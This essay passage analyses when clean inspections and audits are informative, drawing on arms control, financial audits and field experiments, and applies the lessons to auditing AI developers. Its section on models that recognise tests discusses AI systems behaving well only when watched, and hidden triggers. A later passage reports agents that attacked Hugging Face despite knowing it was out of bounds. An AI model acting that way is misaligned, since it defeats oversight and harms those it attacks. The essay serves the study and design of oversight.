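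AI auditors have no equivalent of a significant quantity from which to derive r. A company might need to falsify only one log, the record of the test that its model failed. Under the formula, the auditor would then have to check 190 of the 200 logs, and a sample of 91 would miss the falsified one more than half the time.

The auditor must also recognise a bad log. If an auditor spots a falsified log only half the time, the risk of missing all five in a sample of 91 rises from 5 per cent to about 27 per cent. It rises further if the auditor selects whole weeks of logs instead of single logs and all five bad logs date from the same week, because the sample then contains either all of them or none. Plant inspectors face this problem when pests cluster in one part of a shipment. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, gives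 a separate formula for it.

### The rule of three

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a problem could be when nobody has observed it. If n independent trials produce no events, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of events is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is q, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. For a hundred trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3 per cent.

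Manufacturers use the same calculation in reverse to work out how many samples to test. Quality Digest calculates that a factory can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of its products are good if it tests 59 samples and all are good. For at least 99 per cent, it needs 299. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples. After five trials without an event, it gives an upper limit of 60 per cent, while the exact calculation gives 45 per cent.

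The OPCW's inspectors recorded no unresolved doubts in 200 inspections of industrial and similar sites in 2024. If these sites were a random sample of similar ones, which is only roughly true, the rule of three implies that at most about 1.5 per cent of such inspections would raise one. The limit on actual violations is higher because inspectors can miss them. It is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of inspections and d is the chance that an inspection detects a violation. If inspectors had a one in ten chance of noticing a deliberate violation, the results would be compatible with violations at up to 15 per cent of sites.

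The rule also holds only if the trials resemble the cases people apply it to. If a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 test runs, its rate of sabotage in runs of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent. A rate that low could still mean thousands of cases if customers gave the model a million similar tasks. If their tasks differ from the tests in a way that affects the model's behaviour, the test runs set no upper limit on its rate of sabotage in those tasks.

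### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the post-war inspection teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. After an inspection in November 1990, the agency announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

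This result held up for the material Iraq had declared. The first post-war team quickly located most of it, including some that the Iraqis had buried on farmland during the bombing. But Iraq also had an undeclared programme. In July 1991 it admitted to working on three methods of enriching uranium and to holding nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the programme had escaped detection for a decade. Most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting.

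A routine inspection had almost no chance of detecting this programme, so twenty clean inspections in ten years should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the probability that it existed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, denied that the system had failed. He told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. Nuclear Inspection*) that no inspectors could search every kilometre of a country without information about where to look. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it also implies that their clean results provided no evidence about the rest of the country.

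Kelley reports that inspectors regularly visited three facilities in South Africa and never found weapons activity at them, while the country built seven nuclear devices elsewhere. Building them broke no agreement, because South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to declare only some of its facilities.

Wider access did not expose the Iraqi programme immediately. In May 1991 the first post-war team had the right to go anywhere, but found buildings stripped of equipment and no positive evidence of secret enrichment. It noticed, however, that a site called Tarmiya had a far larger electricity supply than a transformer factory would need, which is what Iraq claimed the site was. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs. Veterans of the American wartime bomb programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it became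 clear that the discs were magnets for enriching uranium. The next team caught up with a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying this equipment. The first inspection found no proof, but its observations helped make the second much more likely to succeed, so dependence between successive inspections can be useful as well as harmful.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN weapons inspectors dismantled what they found in Iraq in the 1990s and left in December 1998. They returned in November 2002, as the United States was preparing for war over the weapons it believed Iraq still had.

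On 15 January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, argued that the absence of new findings by inspectors "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation", according to the Pentagon transcript published by Scoop (2003), a New Zealand news site. He reasoned that Iraq had designed its weapons programmes to continue under inspection. If he was right, the inspectors' detection probability was low and their clean results showed little. But a low detection probability doesn't make a clean result evidence of guilt, because that would require a country with hidden weapons to be more likely to pass an inspection than one without them. Rumsfeld would certainly have counted a discovery against Iraq, so he should have counted the lack of one at least slightly in its favour.

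He also had a better argument. RFE/RL reported his complaint that Saddam Hussein should be showing inspectors how he had dismantled the weapons found in the 1990s. Missing proof of destruction can be evidence, because a country that has destroyed its weapons should usually be able to show it. In this case there was an innocent explanation. Baute describes how the Iraqis secretly destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, and how inspectors later dug in the desert to work out what had been there.

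The new inspections were also far more likely to find something than those of the 1980s. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) counts 237 inspections at about 148 locations, covering more than 1,600 buildings. Most were unannounced, and the Iraqis gave prompt access to every site the agency asked to see, including presidential compounds. A separate United Nations body, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By the end of February, Scoop reported, it had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice at about 350 sites. It saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance that it was coming. Neither body found stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

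The IAEA had direct evidence that one of its methods, a survey of Iraq's rivers, was sensitive, because it picked up traces of radioactive material from permitted medical use. A survey that can detect hospital waste has a good chance of detecting discharges from a secret plutonium programme, so its failure to find any was informative. Kelley, who is sceptical about much of the other environmental sampling in Iraq, considers these negative results useful.

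Interviews were a weaker part of the search. Iraq listed 430 key technical staff from its old programme, but the agency interviewed only 17 people under its new powers, and only two of them agreed to talk in private without a tape recording.

The agency was careful about what it claimed. In late January its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors needed a few more months to give credible assurance (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). On 7 March he told the Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. In the same statement, published by the IAEA as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he mentioned the uncertainty inherent in any verification. The inspections stopped ten days later, and the agency acknowledged in its final report that it had not had time to complete its assessment.

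How far these results should have changed people's minds depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the whole search had an 80 per cent chance of finding a revived nuclear programme. Someone who had thought such a programme 50 per cent likely should then have lowered their estimate to 17 per cent, but someone who had started at 90 per cent should have lowered it only to 64 per cent. People could therefore disbelieve the inspectors without miscalculating, and the larger question is whether their high starting estimates had any good basis.

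Kelley thinks they did not. He reports that much of the information governments gave the inspectors in 2002 consisted of suspicions that were roughly ten years old and that inspectors had already dealt with. Baute partly blames the IAEA itself for failing to publicise what it had established in the 1990s. According to Arms Control Today, a US commission on the intelligence failure found that analysts had presumed Iraq was hiding weapons and so dismissed evidence that it had none. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* adds that the analysts did not consider what Iraq would look like if it had no such programmes. Bayes' theorem requires an answer to that question, because without one nobody can tell whether a piece of evidence favours guilt or innocence.

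After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the occupied country and found no weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* quotes the group's former leader, David Kay, telling Congress that "we were almost all wrong".

The clean results of 1990 and 2003 both came from the IAEA but deserved very different weight. Baute complained that some people still cited the weaknesses of the early inspections as proof that the agency could never give credible assurance. Yet in 2012 the agency concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, and according to Kelley, some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul two years later. A few kilograms are not a weapons programme, but the discovery shows that even the IAEA's strongest conclusion can be wrong.

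### Wirecard

Financial auditors can also repeat a mistake for years. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that Wirecard had the €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in the Philippines. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. In earlier years EY had accepted documents from the trustees who supposedly managed the bank accounts, instead of getting reliable confirmation directly from the banks.

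These ten clean audits were weaker evidence than ten independent checks would have been, because a forged document that deceived the auditors one year could deceive them again the next. A different method, such as asking the bank directly, would have been more informative than another year of the same checks.

Auditors can compound the error if they check less after each clean result. ISO (2022), a sampling standard suitable for financial audits, allows inspectors to use earlier results when setting sample sizes. This is reasonable if the earlier inspections could have found the problem, but clean results from inspections that would have missed it don't justify checking less.

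An AI auditor who relies on logs and documents supplied by the company could miss the same problems every year. Rerunning some of the company's tests would reduce that reliance, but the results would still depend on how good the tests are.

### Models that recognise tests

Plutonium does not behave differently when an inspector is in the room, but an AI model that recognises a test might.

Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage at the UK AI Security Institute and found none. They distinguish two ways a model might recognise a test. One is through the environment, which may contain implausible tools or a poor imitation of a user. They made their environment more realistic by copying the tools and behaviour of Claude Code. Given one simulated and one real transcript of ordinary programming work, the best model picked out the simulation only 62 per cent of the time, compared with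 50 per cent for guessing.

A model may also recognize a test from the task itself. A request to change another model's values may look like a test however realistic the setting is. Souly and colleagues think such recognition may be unavoidable, because the risks arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. They point out that it need not invalidate a test if the same tasks also occur in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. But that depends on how closely the tests match the work that companies later assign to their models.

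It is also hard to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. One measure used by Souly and colleagues counts how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, so it misses suspicion that the model doesn't mention. The software that runs the tests can also rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try a different approach. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may select conversations in which the suspicion is merely hidden, though they expect the effect to be small with current models.

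If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more testing can expose it only if it fails to recognise some of the tests. Suppose that it recognises 36 per cent of them, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested when its reasoning was switched on. A test that would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the model then has a 19 per cent chance. If the probability that the model is dangerous starts at 10 per cent, five clean tests would reduce it to 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent if the model never recognised a test. More tests could make up the difference. But if half of all dangerous models recognised every test of this kind, the probability could never fall below 5.3 per cent, however many clean tests there were. The same problem arises with a model that waits for a trigger the testers do not know about.

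This limits how much the four models' good behaviour proves, and Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" for one of them, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5. None of this is evidence that the models would have misbehaved if they had been sure nobody was watching.

Testers could measure their detection probability by including a model they know to be bad. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their automatic grader because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to compare with the false alarms. A model trained to sabotage research would supply confirmed cases, much as detecting hospital isotopes in Iraq's rivers showed that the survey there worked. A high detection rate on that model would still not prove that the test could catch a model that hid its intentions in some other way.

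### Models that change between audits

The calculation so far assumes that a violation either exists from the beginning or never occurs. But a company may begin one after an audit, or release a new model with a fault that the old one lacked. Let c be the chance that a violation begins between two audits at a company that had none, and suppose it then continues until someone finds it. If c is smaller than d, the probability of a violation just before each audit approaches c/d over a long run of clean results.

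If c is 2 per cent and d is 30 per cent, this limit is 6.7 per cent, and each clean audit then lowers the probability only to 4.8 per cent before it rises again. Five clean audits lower a starting probability of 10 per cent to 5.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent if c were zero. If d is also 2 per cent, the probability of a violation rises from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent by the fifth clean audit, because each audit lowers it by less than it rises between audits.

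The lack of inspections in Iraq after 1998 is a reason not to dismiss everyone who worried about the country in 2002. In October 1997 the IAEA had reported no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of material for a weapon. But Baute considered a four-year gap in inspections significant, given how much Iraq had achieved between 1987 and 1990. Satellite images could not fill this gap, and inspectors had to return before the 1997 finding could be relied on as before.

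AI developers replace their models much faster than countries build enrichment plants. METR reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and five months later it reviewed the risk from a different model, Opus 4.6. The first review still has some bearing on Opus 4.6, because the same company made all three models and probably used some of the same training methods, but nobody has measured how much assurance carries over from one model to the next.

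The ability to recognise tests also changes between models. In tests by Souly and colleagues, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. But when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use. Testers who had counted only the mentions would have concluded that their tests had become more convincing.

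## Why continue inspections that find nothing?

The calculations so far assume that a violation already exists and that inspectors either find it or miss it. But companies and governments usually choose whether to break a rule, knowing that inspectors may come. If the prospect of an inspection deters them, inspectors will find nothing for as long as they keep coming, but their visits will still be useful. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the penalty, the probability of detection, and whether the failure was deliberate.

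### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, describes an early example. Its inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Researchers have since applied inspection games to tax audits, pollution and fare evasion.

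The simplest version needs four quantities. A violation is worth b to a company if nobody detects it and costs the company a penalty f if somebody does. Inspectors come with probability q, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d. A company that complies gains and loses nothing. The average payoff from a violation is then

(1 − qd)b − qdf

and violating stops paying once q exceeds

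b / [d(b + f)]

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control, stated in terms of the chance that a violation escapes detection.

Suppose that b = 10, f = 90 and d = 0.5. The threshold is then 10/(0.5 × 100), or 0.2, so random inspections in slightly more than one year in five make violating unprofitable on average. This is true even though each inspection would miss half of all violations and a violator would have only about a 10 per cent chance of being caught in any one year. The threshold rises quickly if inspections are weaker or the penalty is smaller.

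| Gain (b) | Penalty (f) | Detection probability (d) | Inspection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 5% | Impossible |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | Impossible |

If inspections catch only one violation in twenty, even a guaranteed inspection every year would not deter this company. Without a penalty, no number of inspections would deter it unless detection was certain.

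The model assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about its average payoff, and that compliant companies always pass. Penalties for compliant companies weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. If each inspection had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly costing a compliant company 20, the threshold in the first row would rise from 20 to about 20.8 per cent.

Arms control officials have often criticised such models for assuming that a government might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that showing compliance is a government's best choice requires working out what it would get by cheating.

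### Why inspectors are tempted to stop

Once the threat of inspection makes a company certain to comply, an inspector who pays for every visit has a reason to stop visiting, because the visits will find nothing. But if the inspector stops, the company again benefits from violating, so inspecting becomes worthwhile again.

In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides act partly at random. The inspector visits 20 per cent of the time, which leaves the company indifferent between complying and violating. The company violates just often enough for the expected value of a visit to equal its cost. If a visit costs 1, has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and each catch is worth 50 to the inspector, the company violates 4 per cent of the time, because 0.04 × 0.5 × 50 = 1. An inspectorate that must justify each visit by what it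 expects to find can therefore continue only if some violations continue.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that a single inspector would pay for himself, because many passengers would travel without a ticket and he would collect a lot of fines. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. Revenue from fines is a poor measure of the inspectors' value, because the transport company mainly wants people to pay their fares.

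The inspector can avoid this problem by giving up the freedom to stop. In 1966 Michael Maschler analysed an inspector who announces the odds of an inspection in advance and lets a random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide each time. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends Maschler's result and shows that this commitment leaves the inspector's odds unchanged, but the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain. In the example above, a binding promise to inspect slightly more than 20 per cent of the time would reduce violations from 4 per cent to zero at almost the same cost. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, argue that the inspector is the natural party to commit first, because it can announce its strategy openly, while a party with a legal duty to comply can't announce that it will violate.

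A promise binds an inspector only if somebody can enforce it. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, lists reasons why regulators may break their promises, including political pressure and the difficulty of proving in court that a regulator failed to act at random as promised. A court can easily see whether a yearly audit took place, but it can't tell from one year without an audit whether officials really gave it a 20 per cent chance. Deciding whether to audit by a public random draw would solve this problem.

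Ahmadzadeh also finds that a regulator who can't commit to inspecting can sometimes make inspections credible by committing to a strict rule that applies if she skips one. The rule is so strict that the firm would rather leave the market, so the regulator gains nothing by skipping. A state could apply this to AI by letting a developer's permission to release new models lapse whenever an audit doesn't take place. The Illinois act takes a simpler approach and writes the yearly audit into law, so officials who lose interest after clean reports can't cancel it without going back to the legislature. The White House Accord sets no interval between audits, so it doesn't commit anyone to a second one.

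Even a binding promise can fail if it sets a fixed number of visits and the company can count them. Suppose that inspectors must visit exactly once in twelve months, always catch a violation in progress, and can impose a penalty nine times the gain from violating. By von Stengel's formulas, their best plan is to visit in the last month 10 times in 21 and otherwise to choose evenly among the first eleven months. The company can still wait for the visit and violate afterwards, and it will get that chance about half the time. If the inspectors instead decided independently each month, with slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of a visit, violating would never be worth the risk, and they would make about 1.2 visits a year on average. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set such a frequency, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed quota.

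### Evidence from Indonesia and California

Inspections that find nothing may be deterring violations, but a clean record can't confirm this, because inspections that can't detect violations would produce the same record. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* reports that Iraq apparently held back from some weapons programmes for fear that inspectors would catch it. The paper suggests that deterrence may be one reason inspectors have made few spectacular discoveries, but acknowledges that nobody can quantify the effect. Better evidence comes from studies in which someone other than the inspectors measured the outcome.

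Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Projects normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In about half of the villages, Olken raised the chance to 100 per cent, and the builders knew that auditors would come. To measure theft, independent engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost and compared this with what the village had reported spending.

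*Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, reports that the certainty of an audit reduced the share of road spending that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. The share fell because more materials went into the roads, while reported prices stayed the same. The auditors belonged to an agency that many people considered corrupt, so even imperfect inspectors can change behaviour.

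This is strong evidence that the prospect of an audit matters, because the villages differed in the chance of an audit and the measurement did not rely on the auditors. But almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. In the inspection game's terms, the detection probability or the penalty must have been too low for many officials, and inspecting more often could not have helped because q was already 1. The experiment also compared only two audit rates, 4 and 100 per cent, so it does not show the effect of rates in between.

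From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared what happened after inspection at 409 of these workplaces with what happened at 409 that had been eligible but not chosen. Each comparison firm came from the same industry and region, and where several were available, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees.

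The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change the incentive to file those. They didn't use the logs that firms kept for the safety agency, because inspectors often order firms to keep better logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. After the federal agency fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled.

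Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The reduction appeared to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported no detectable effect on employment, payroll, sales or firm survival. The estimate for sales ranged from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a moderate loss remains possible. Most earlier studies without random selection also found that inspections reduced injuries.

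Levine also said the method did not measure how the threat of an inspection affected other workplaces. If uninspected firms took more care because an inspector might come, the study underestimated the total benefit. Its results are averages over all inspected firms, whatever the inspectors found, so they don't show how much an inspection that finds nothing achieves.

Road builders and factory owners differ from AI developers in many ways, and neither study involved inspectors who had found nothing for years. Still, the two studies together make it reasonable to expect outside checks to change behaviour even when the checks are far from perfect.

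### Failures that nobody chose

Deterrence works only when someone weighs a penalty before acting, but many of the failures an AI auditor might look for are accidents, such as a monitoring filter that stopped covering some traffic without anyone noticing.

The California results are encouraging here, because employers don't plan injuries. Levine suggests that inspected firms may have corrected a cited fault, learned something from the inspector, or simply paid more attention to safety. Any of these can happen at a firm that isn't deliberately breaking the rules. But an inspection that finds nothing corrects no faults and probably teaches little, so its benefit is mostly the extra attention, including anything the company fixed before the visit. A company can also choose to be careless, by giving its safety staff too little time or money, and a penalty can deter that choice.

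A long run of clean results is therefore more suspicious when inspectors are looking for negligence than when they are looking for deliberate violations. Inspectors who look for honest mistakes in a complicated organisation should usually find some, as chemical weapons inspectors do in more than half of their visits. If auditors examine a large AI developer's records for several years and never find an error, they are probably not looking closely enough, since deterrence would not convincingly explain the result.

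AI models are harder still to deter. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of bounds and took part anyway. They would not have considered a fine on OpenAI unless someone had trained them to. A penalty can deter only the people who decide how carefully to train, isolate and monitor the agents. Auditors would therefore deter more if penalties applied to failures these people control, such as keeping incomplete records of incidents, reporting them late or not acting on warnings. Penalising every discovery of bad model behaviour could discourage a company from looking for it.

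### Promises without penalties

The White House Accord has no legal sanctions. If f is zero, the threshold becomes q = 1/d, and no schedule of audits can deter a violation unless detection is certain. In practice f is above zero, because a company could lose customers, staff or political goodwill if people learned that it had broken its word. But the milestones agreed for the Accord do not require publication of an auditor's findings, and if a company keeps a bad report private, it may avoid most of these losses, leaving f close to zero.

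Legal penalties may also be too small. If a yearly audit had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the Illinois act's maximum fine of $3 million would by itself deter only violations worth less than $3 million to the company. A company that broke several rules could owe more, and bad publicity would harm it further, but delaying the release of a leading model could easily cost it more than the fines and bad publicity combined.

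Revill and colleagues give several reasons besides penalties why governments comply with arms control treaties, including their own security, a reputation for reliability, pressure from the treaty's supporters at home, and habit. Treaties can also reward membership. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gives a country with a chemical industry a strong reason to join. Government agencies could put similar pressure on AI developers by buying only from companies that accept audits.

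These other motives also weaken the argument for inspections, because a party that would comply anyway does not need to be deterred. Revill and colleagues find that serious violations of treaties on weapons of mass destruction are rare but can deeply damage the treaty and wider security. Most of the deterrent value of an inspection system therefore comes from deterring the few parties that might otherwise violate, and inspectors often can't tell in advance which parties these are.

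Penalties also depend on someone being willing to impose them. The Arms Control Association complains that people confuse the effectiveness of inspections with that of the response to their findings. It says the UN Security Council and individual governments have often been reluctant to act on serious violations. If potential violators expect the same reluctance, they will treat f as small even if the official penalty is heavy.

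### Reassuring others and clearing the innocent

Besides deterring the inspected party, inspections that find nothing can change how others behave. Revill and colleagues note that when governments can see and predict each other's actions, they may be able to keep smaller forces and a less aggressive military posture. Similarly, an AI developer that believes its rivals are skipping safety tests may feel pressure to do the same, and credible audits of those rivals could relieve some of that pressure. This benefit depends on the audits having a reasonable chance of detecting violations.

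The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has the longest clean record of this kind. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and lets countries with full rights under the treaty send observers to one another's stations at any time. Decades of these visits have exposed no serious military violation, probably more because Antarctica has little military value than because inspections deter cheating. The Arms Control Association includes the treaty among early agreements that affected no country's vital interests and gave no access to the most important weapons. In the inspection game, b would be close to zero, so little deterrence would be needed. The visits still give countries with competing territorial claims a regular chance to see that nobody is building a military base. They are evidence that governments can accept clean inspections for generations, but not that inspections would restrain AI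 developers, who have far more to gain from breaking the rules.

The inspected party can benefit too. Baute, of the IAEA's Iraq office, wrote that inspection gives it "the opportunity to demonstrate the reality of its compliance" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). In the late 1980s an American team visited suspected submarine tunnels in the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers inspected some of each other's radar stations. These visits helped clear up ambiguities related to arms control agreements.

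Inspectors who have already visited a place can also correct mistaken accusations. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at a suspected chemical weapons site in Iraq. They were probably water trucks, and UN inspectors had already seen them close up. The inspectors' knowledge did not prevent the war. The value of a clean inspection depends on whether the accusers are prepared to listen, and Vice President Dick Cheney had called such inspections "at best useless" shortly before the inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002.

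An AI developer might face a rumour that it had secretly trained a dangerous model. Auditors who had been checking its computing records all year could answer the rumour quickly, while auditors who arrived only after the accusation would depend on records the company could have altered. An honest company therefore has a reason to want inspections even when it expects them to find nothing.

### Continuity of knowledge in Iran

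Inspections that find nothing also maintain continuity of knowledge, which inspectors need most when something changes. In April 2021 IAEA inspectors verified that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent (power stations use about 5 per cent and weapons about 90). They could verify this promptly because they already had access to the plants and knew how the equipment had been used.

On 28 June 2025, after Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran announced that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA. It also removed cameras and other monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, according to an article that Georgia Tech republished from The Conversation. Outsiders could no longer tell how much enriched uranium Iran was producing or how quickly, because satellites can't see what centrifuges are doing inside a building. After the new strikes of February 2026, the little remaining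 verification stopped.

Returning inspectors will be able to measure the material that Iran shows them, but they may never find out what happened while they were away. Some material could have gone to a place they don't know about, and no record exists that would reveal the transfer. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009 and expanded its weapons work within a few years. Other countries now have to follow that work through satellite images, seismic signals and traces of radioactive gas in the air.

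So cancelling an uneventful inspection can save much less money than the resulting gap in the records costs. The gap would be even harder to fill at an AI company, because computing leaves nothing behind to measure. But this is mainly a reason to keep the meters, logs and cameras running, and it does not show that auditors need to repeat every interview and model test each year.

### Are the inspections just a ritual?

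Sceptics object that supporters of inspections take violations as evidence that inspections are necessary, and a lack of violations as evidence that they work. This reasoning can justify continuing any inspection forever, because it counts every possible result as support. Inspectorates also employ people who want to keep their jobs, and governments may value the appearance of control more than control itself.

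The INF Treaty offers some support for this view. Inspections continued for ten years after both sides had eliminated the banned missiles, and totalled 851. The Arms Control Association, which generally favours inspections, considers this "probably a case of verification overkill". In partial defence of the inspections, the inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate still had a lookalike missile to check for, and the quota of short-notice visits fell over time. But the quota followed a timetable fixed in 1987, regardless of what inspectors found or how likely they were to find anything.

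A better answer to the charge of circular reasoning is that both explanations of a clean record can be tested. If inspectors deter violations, there should be fewer where inspections are more likely. That was true in Indonesia, where people other than the inspectors measured the theft. If inspectors can find violations, they should catch most of those planted as a test. An AI company could let a third party alter some of its logs without telling the auditors, and a regulator could randomly vary the frequency of minor checks and compare the incidents that followed. If neither test showed any benefit, defenders of the inspections would have to justify them by reassurance or continuity, or give them up.

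### Could audits create false assurance?

An audit can do more harm than no audit if it persuades other people to stop looking. Journalists, customers, employees and legislators may assume that the auditors have dealt with the matter. The company may present a narrow finding as evidence that it is safe overall, and a worried employee may stay silent because the auditors have already visited. The Arms Control Association warns the public against both false confidence in inspections and disappointment when they fail to achieve the impossible.

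A weak audit could even encourage violations. The company in the earlier example gains 10 from a violation and loses 90 if caught, so it complies if its chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. If employees and journalists have a 12 per cent chance of exposing a violation each year, the company complies without an audit. Suppose a yearly audit with a 4 per cent chance of detecting a violation is then introduced, and employees and journalists become less vigilant. If their chance of exposing a violation falls to 5 per cent, the total chance of exposure falls to about 8.8 per cent, and the company now expects to gain from a violation.

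There is some evidence that people do relax. In his Indonesian experiment, Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the road projects themselves, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' involvement greatly reduced missing spending where there was no government audit, but that the effect vanished where there was one. They argue that a credible official check can discourage people from doing their own. The audits may instead have already stopped the kinds of theft that villagers could have prevented.

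In Indonesia the audits still did more good than harm on average, because they were strong enough to reduce theft on their own. The danger is greatest when audits are shallow but sound impressive, and the Accord would permit such audits. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating what they did not examine and estimating how likely they were to catch a given failure. Legislators can protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents whether or not they have passed an audit. These measures would not stop a company from quoting only the favourable parts of a report. No study has yet measured whether readers of AI audits pay attention to the limits auditors state.

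### The biological weapons protocol

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections would expose government and company secrets while doing little to detect a hidden weapons programme. Biotechnology firms feared that inspectors would leak valuable information to competitors. Without American support the negotiations collapsed.

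The technical basis for this objection is strong. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism with ordinary equipment, has innocent reasons to own that equipment, and can destroy the evidence quickly. The inspection game shows that if the detection probability is very low, no realistic number of visits will deter a violator. Yet every visit puts an honest laboratory's secrets at some risk. AI companies could make a similar case. A competitor who obtained the file containing a trained model would have the product itself, and an auditor with a few weeks' access might still miss a deliberate deception.

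Arms control history partly answers the concern about secrecy. For decades the Soviet Union rejected inspections as spying. In 1948 its representative at the United Nations, Jacob Malik, said it would be folly to disclose everything, because other countries could learn what they wanted and then find a pretext for dropping disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev said an American negotiator who promised to look only at relevant sites was like a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. He later regretted the Soviet refusals. By the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted inspections of working missile bases, and his negotiators were proposing some inspections that the Americans could not accept.

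The Soviet military still had secrets in 1987, but its leaders now wanted an agreement, and negotiators had worked out detailed limits on what inspectors could see. International inspectorates also guard their raw data closely. Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, said he would dismiss any staff member found to be working for another agency. Such rules lower the risk of a leak but can't remove it.

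Better secrecy rules do not answer the objection that inspections would fail to detect violations. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme under a convention without inspections, but that doesn't show that the inspections proposed in 2001 would have found such a programme. For AI, the chance of detection depends on the claim being checked. Auditors who re-run randomly chosen tests have a measurable chance of catching falsified results, and a company can confine that work to its own secured computers. But auditors who spend three weeks reading documents have almost no chance of finding a secret training run. In that case the American objection of 2001 is correct, and more such visits would expose secrets without deterring violations or justifying reassurance.

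## What should audits cover, and how often, after clean results?

A company that has passed several audits will probably ask for shorter or less frequent ones. Whether auditors should agree depends partly on what the earlier audits covered, because a clean record for one model is no reason to check the company's other models less.

### One model, every system or the whole company

The narrowest audit covers one model, usually one about to go on sale. A wider audit covers all the company's AI systems, including unfinished models, versions made for individual customers and tools that only employees use. The widest also covers the company's computing hardware and its governance, such as who may approve a release and how staff report incidents.

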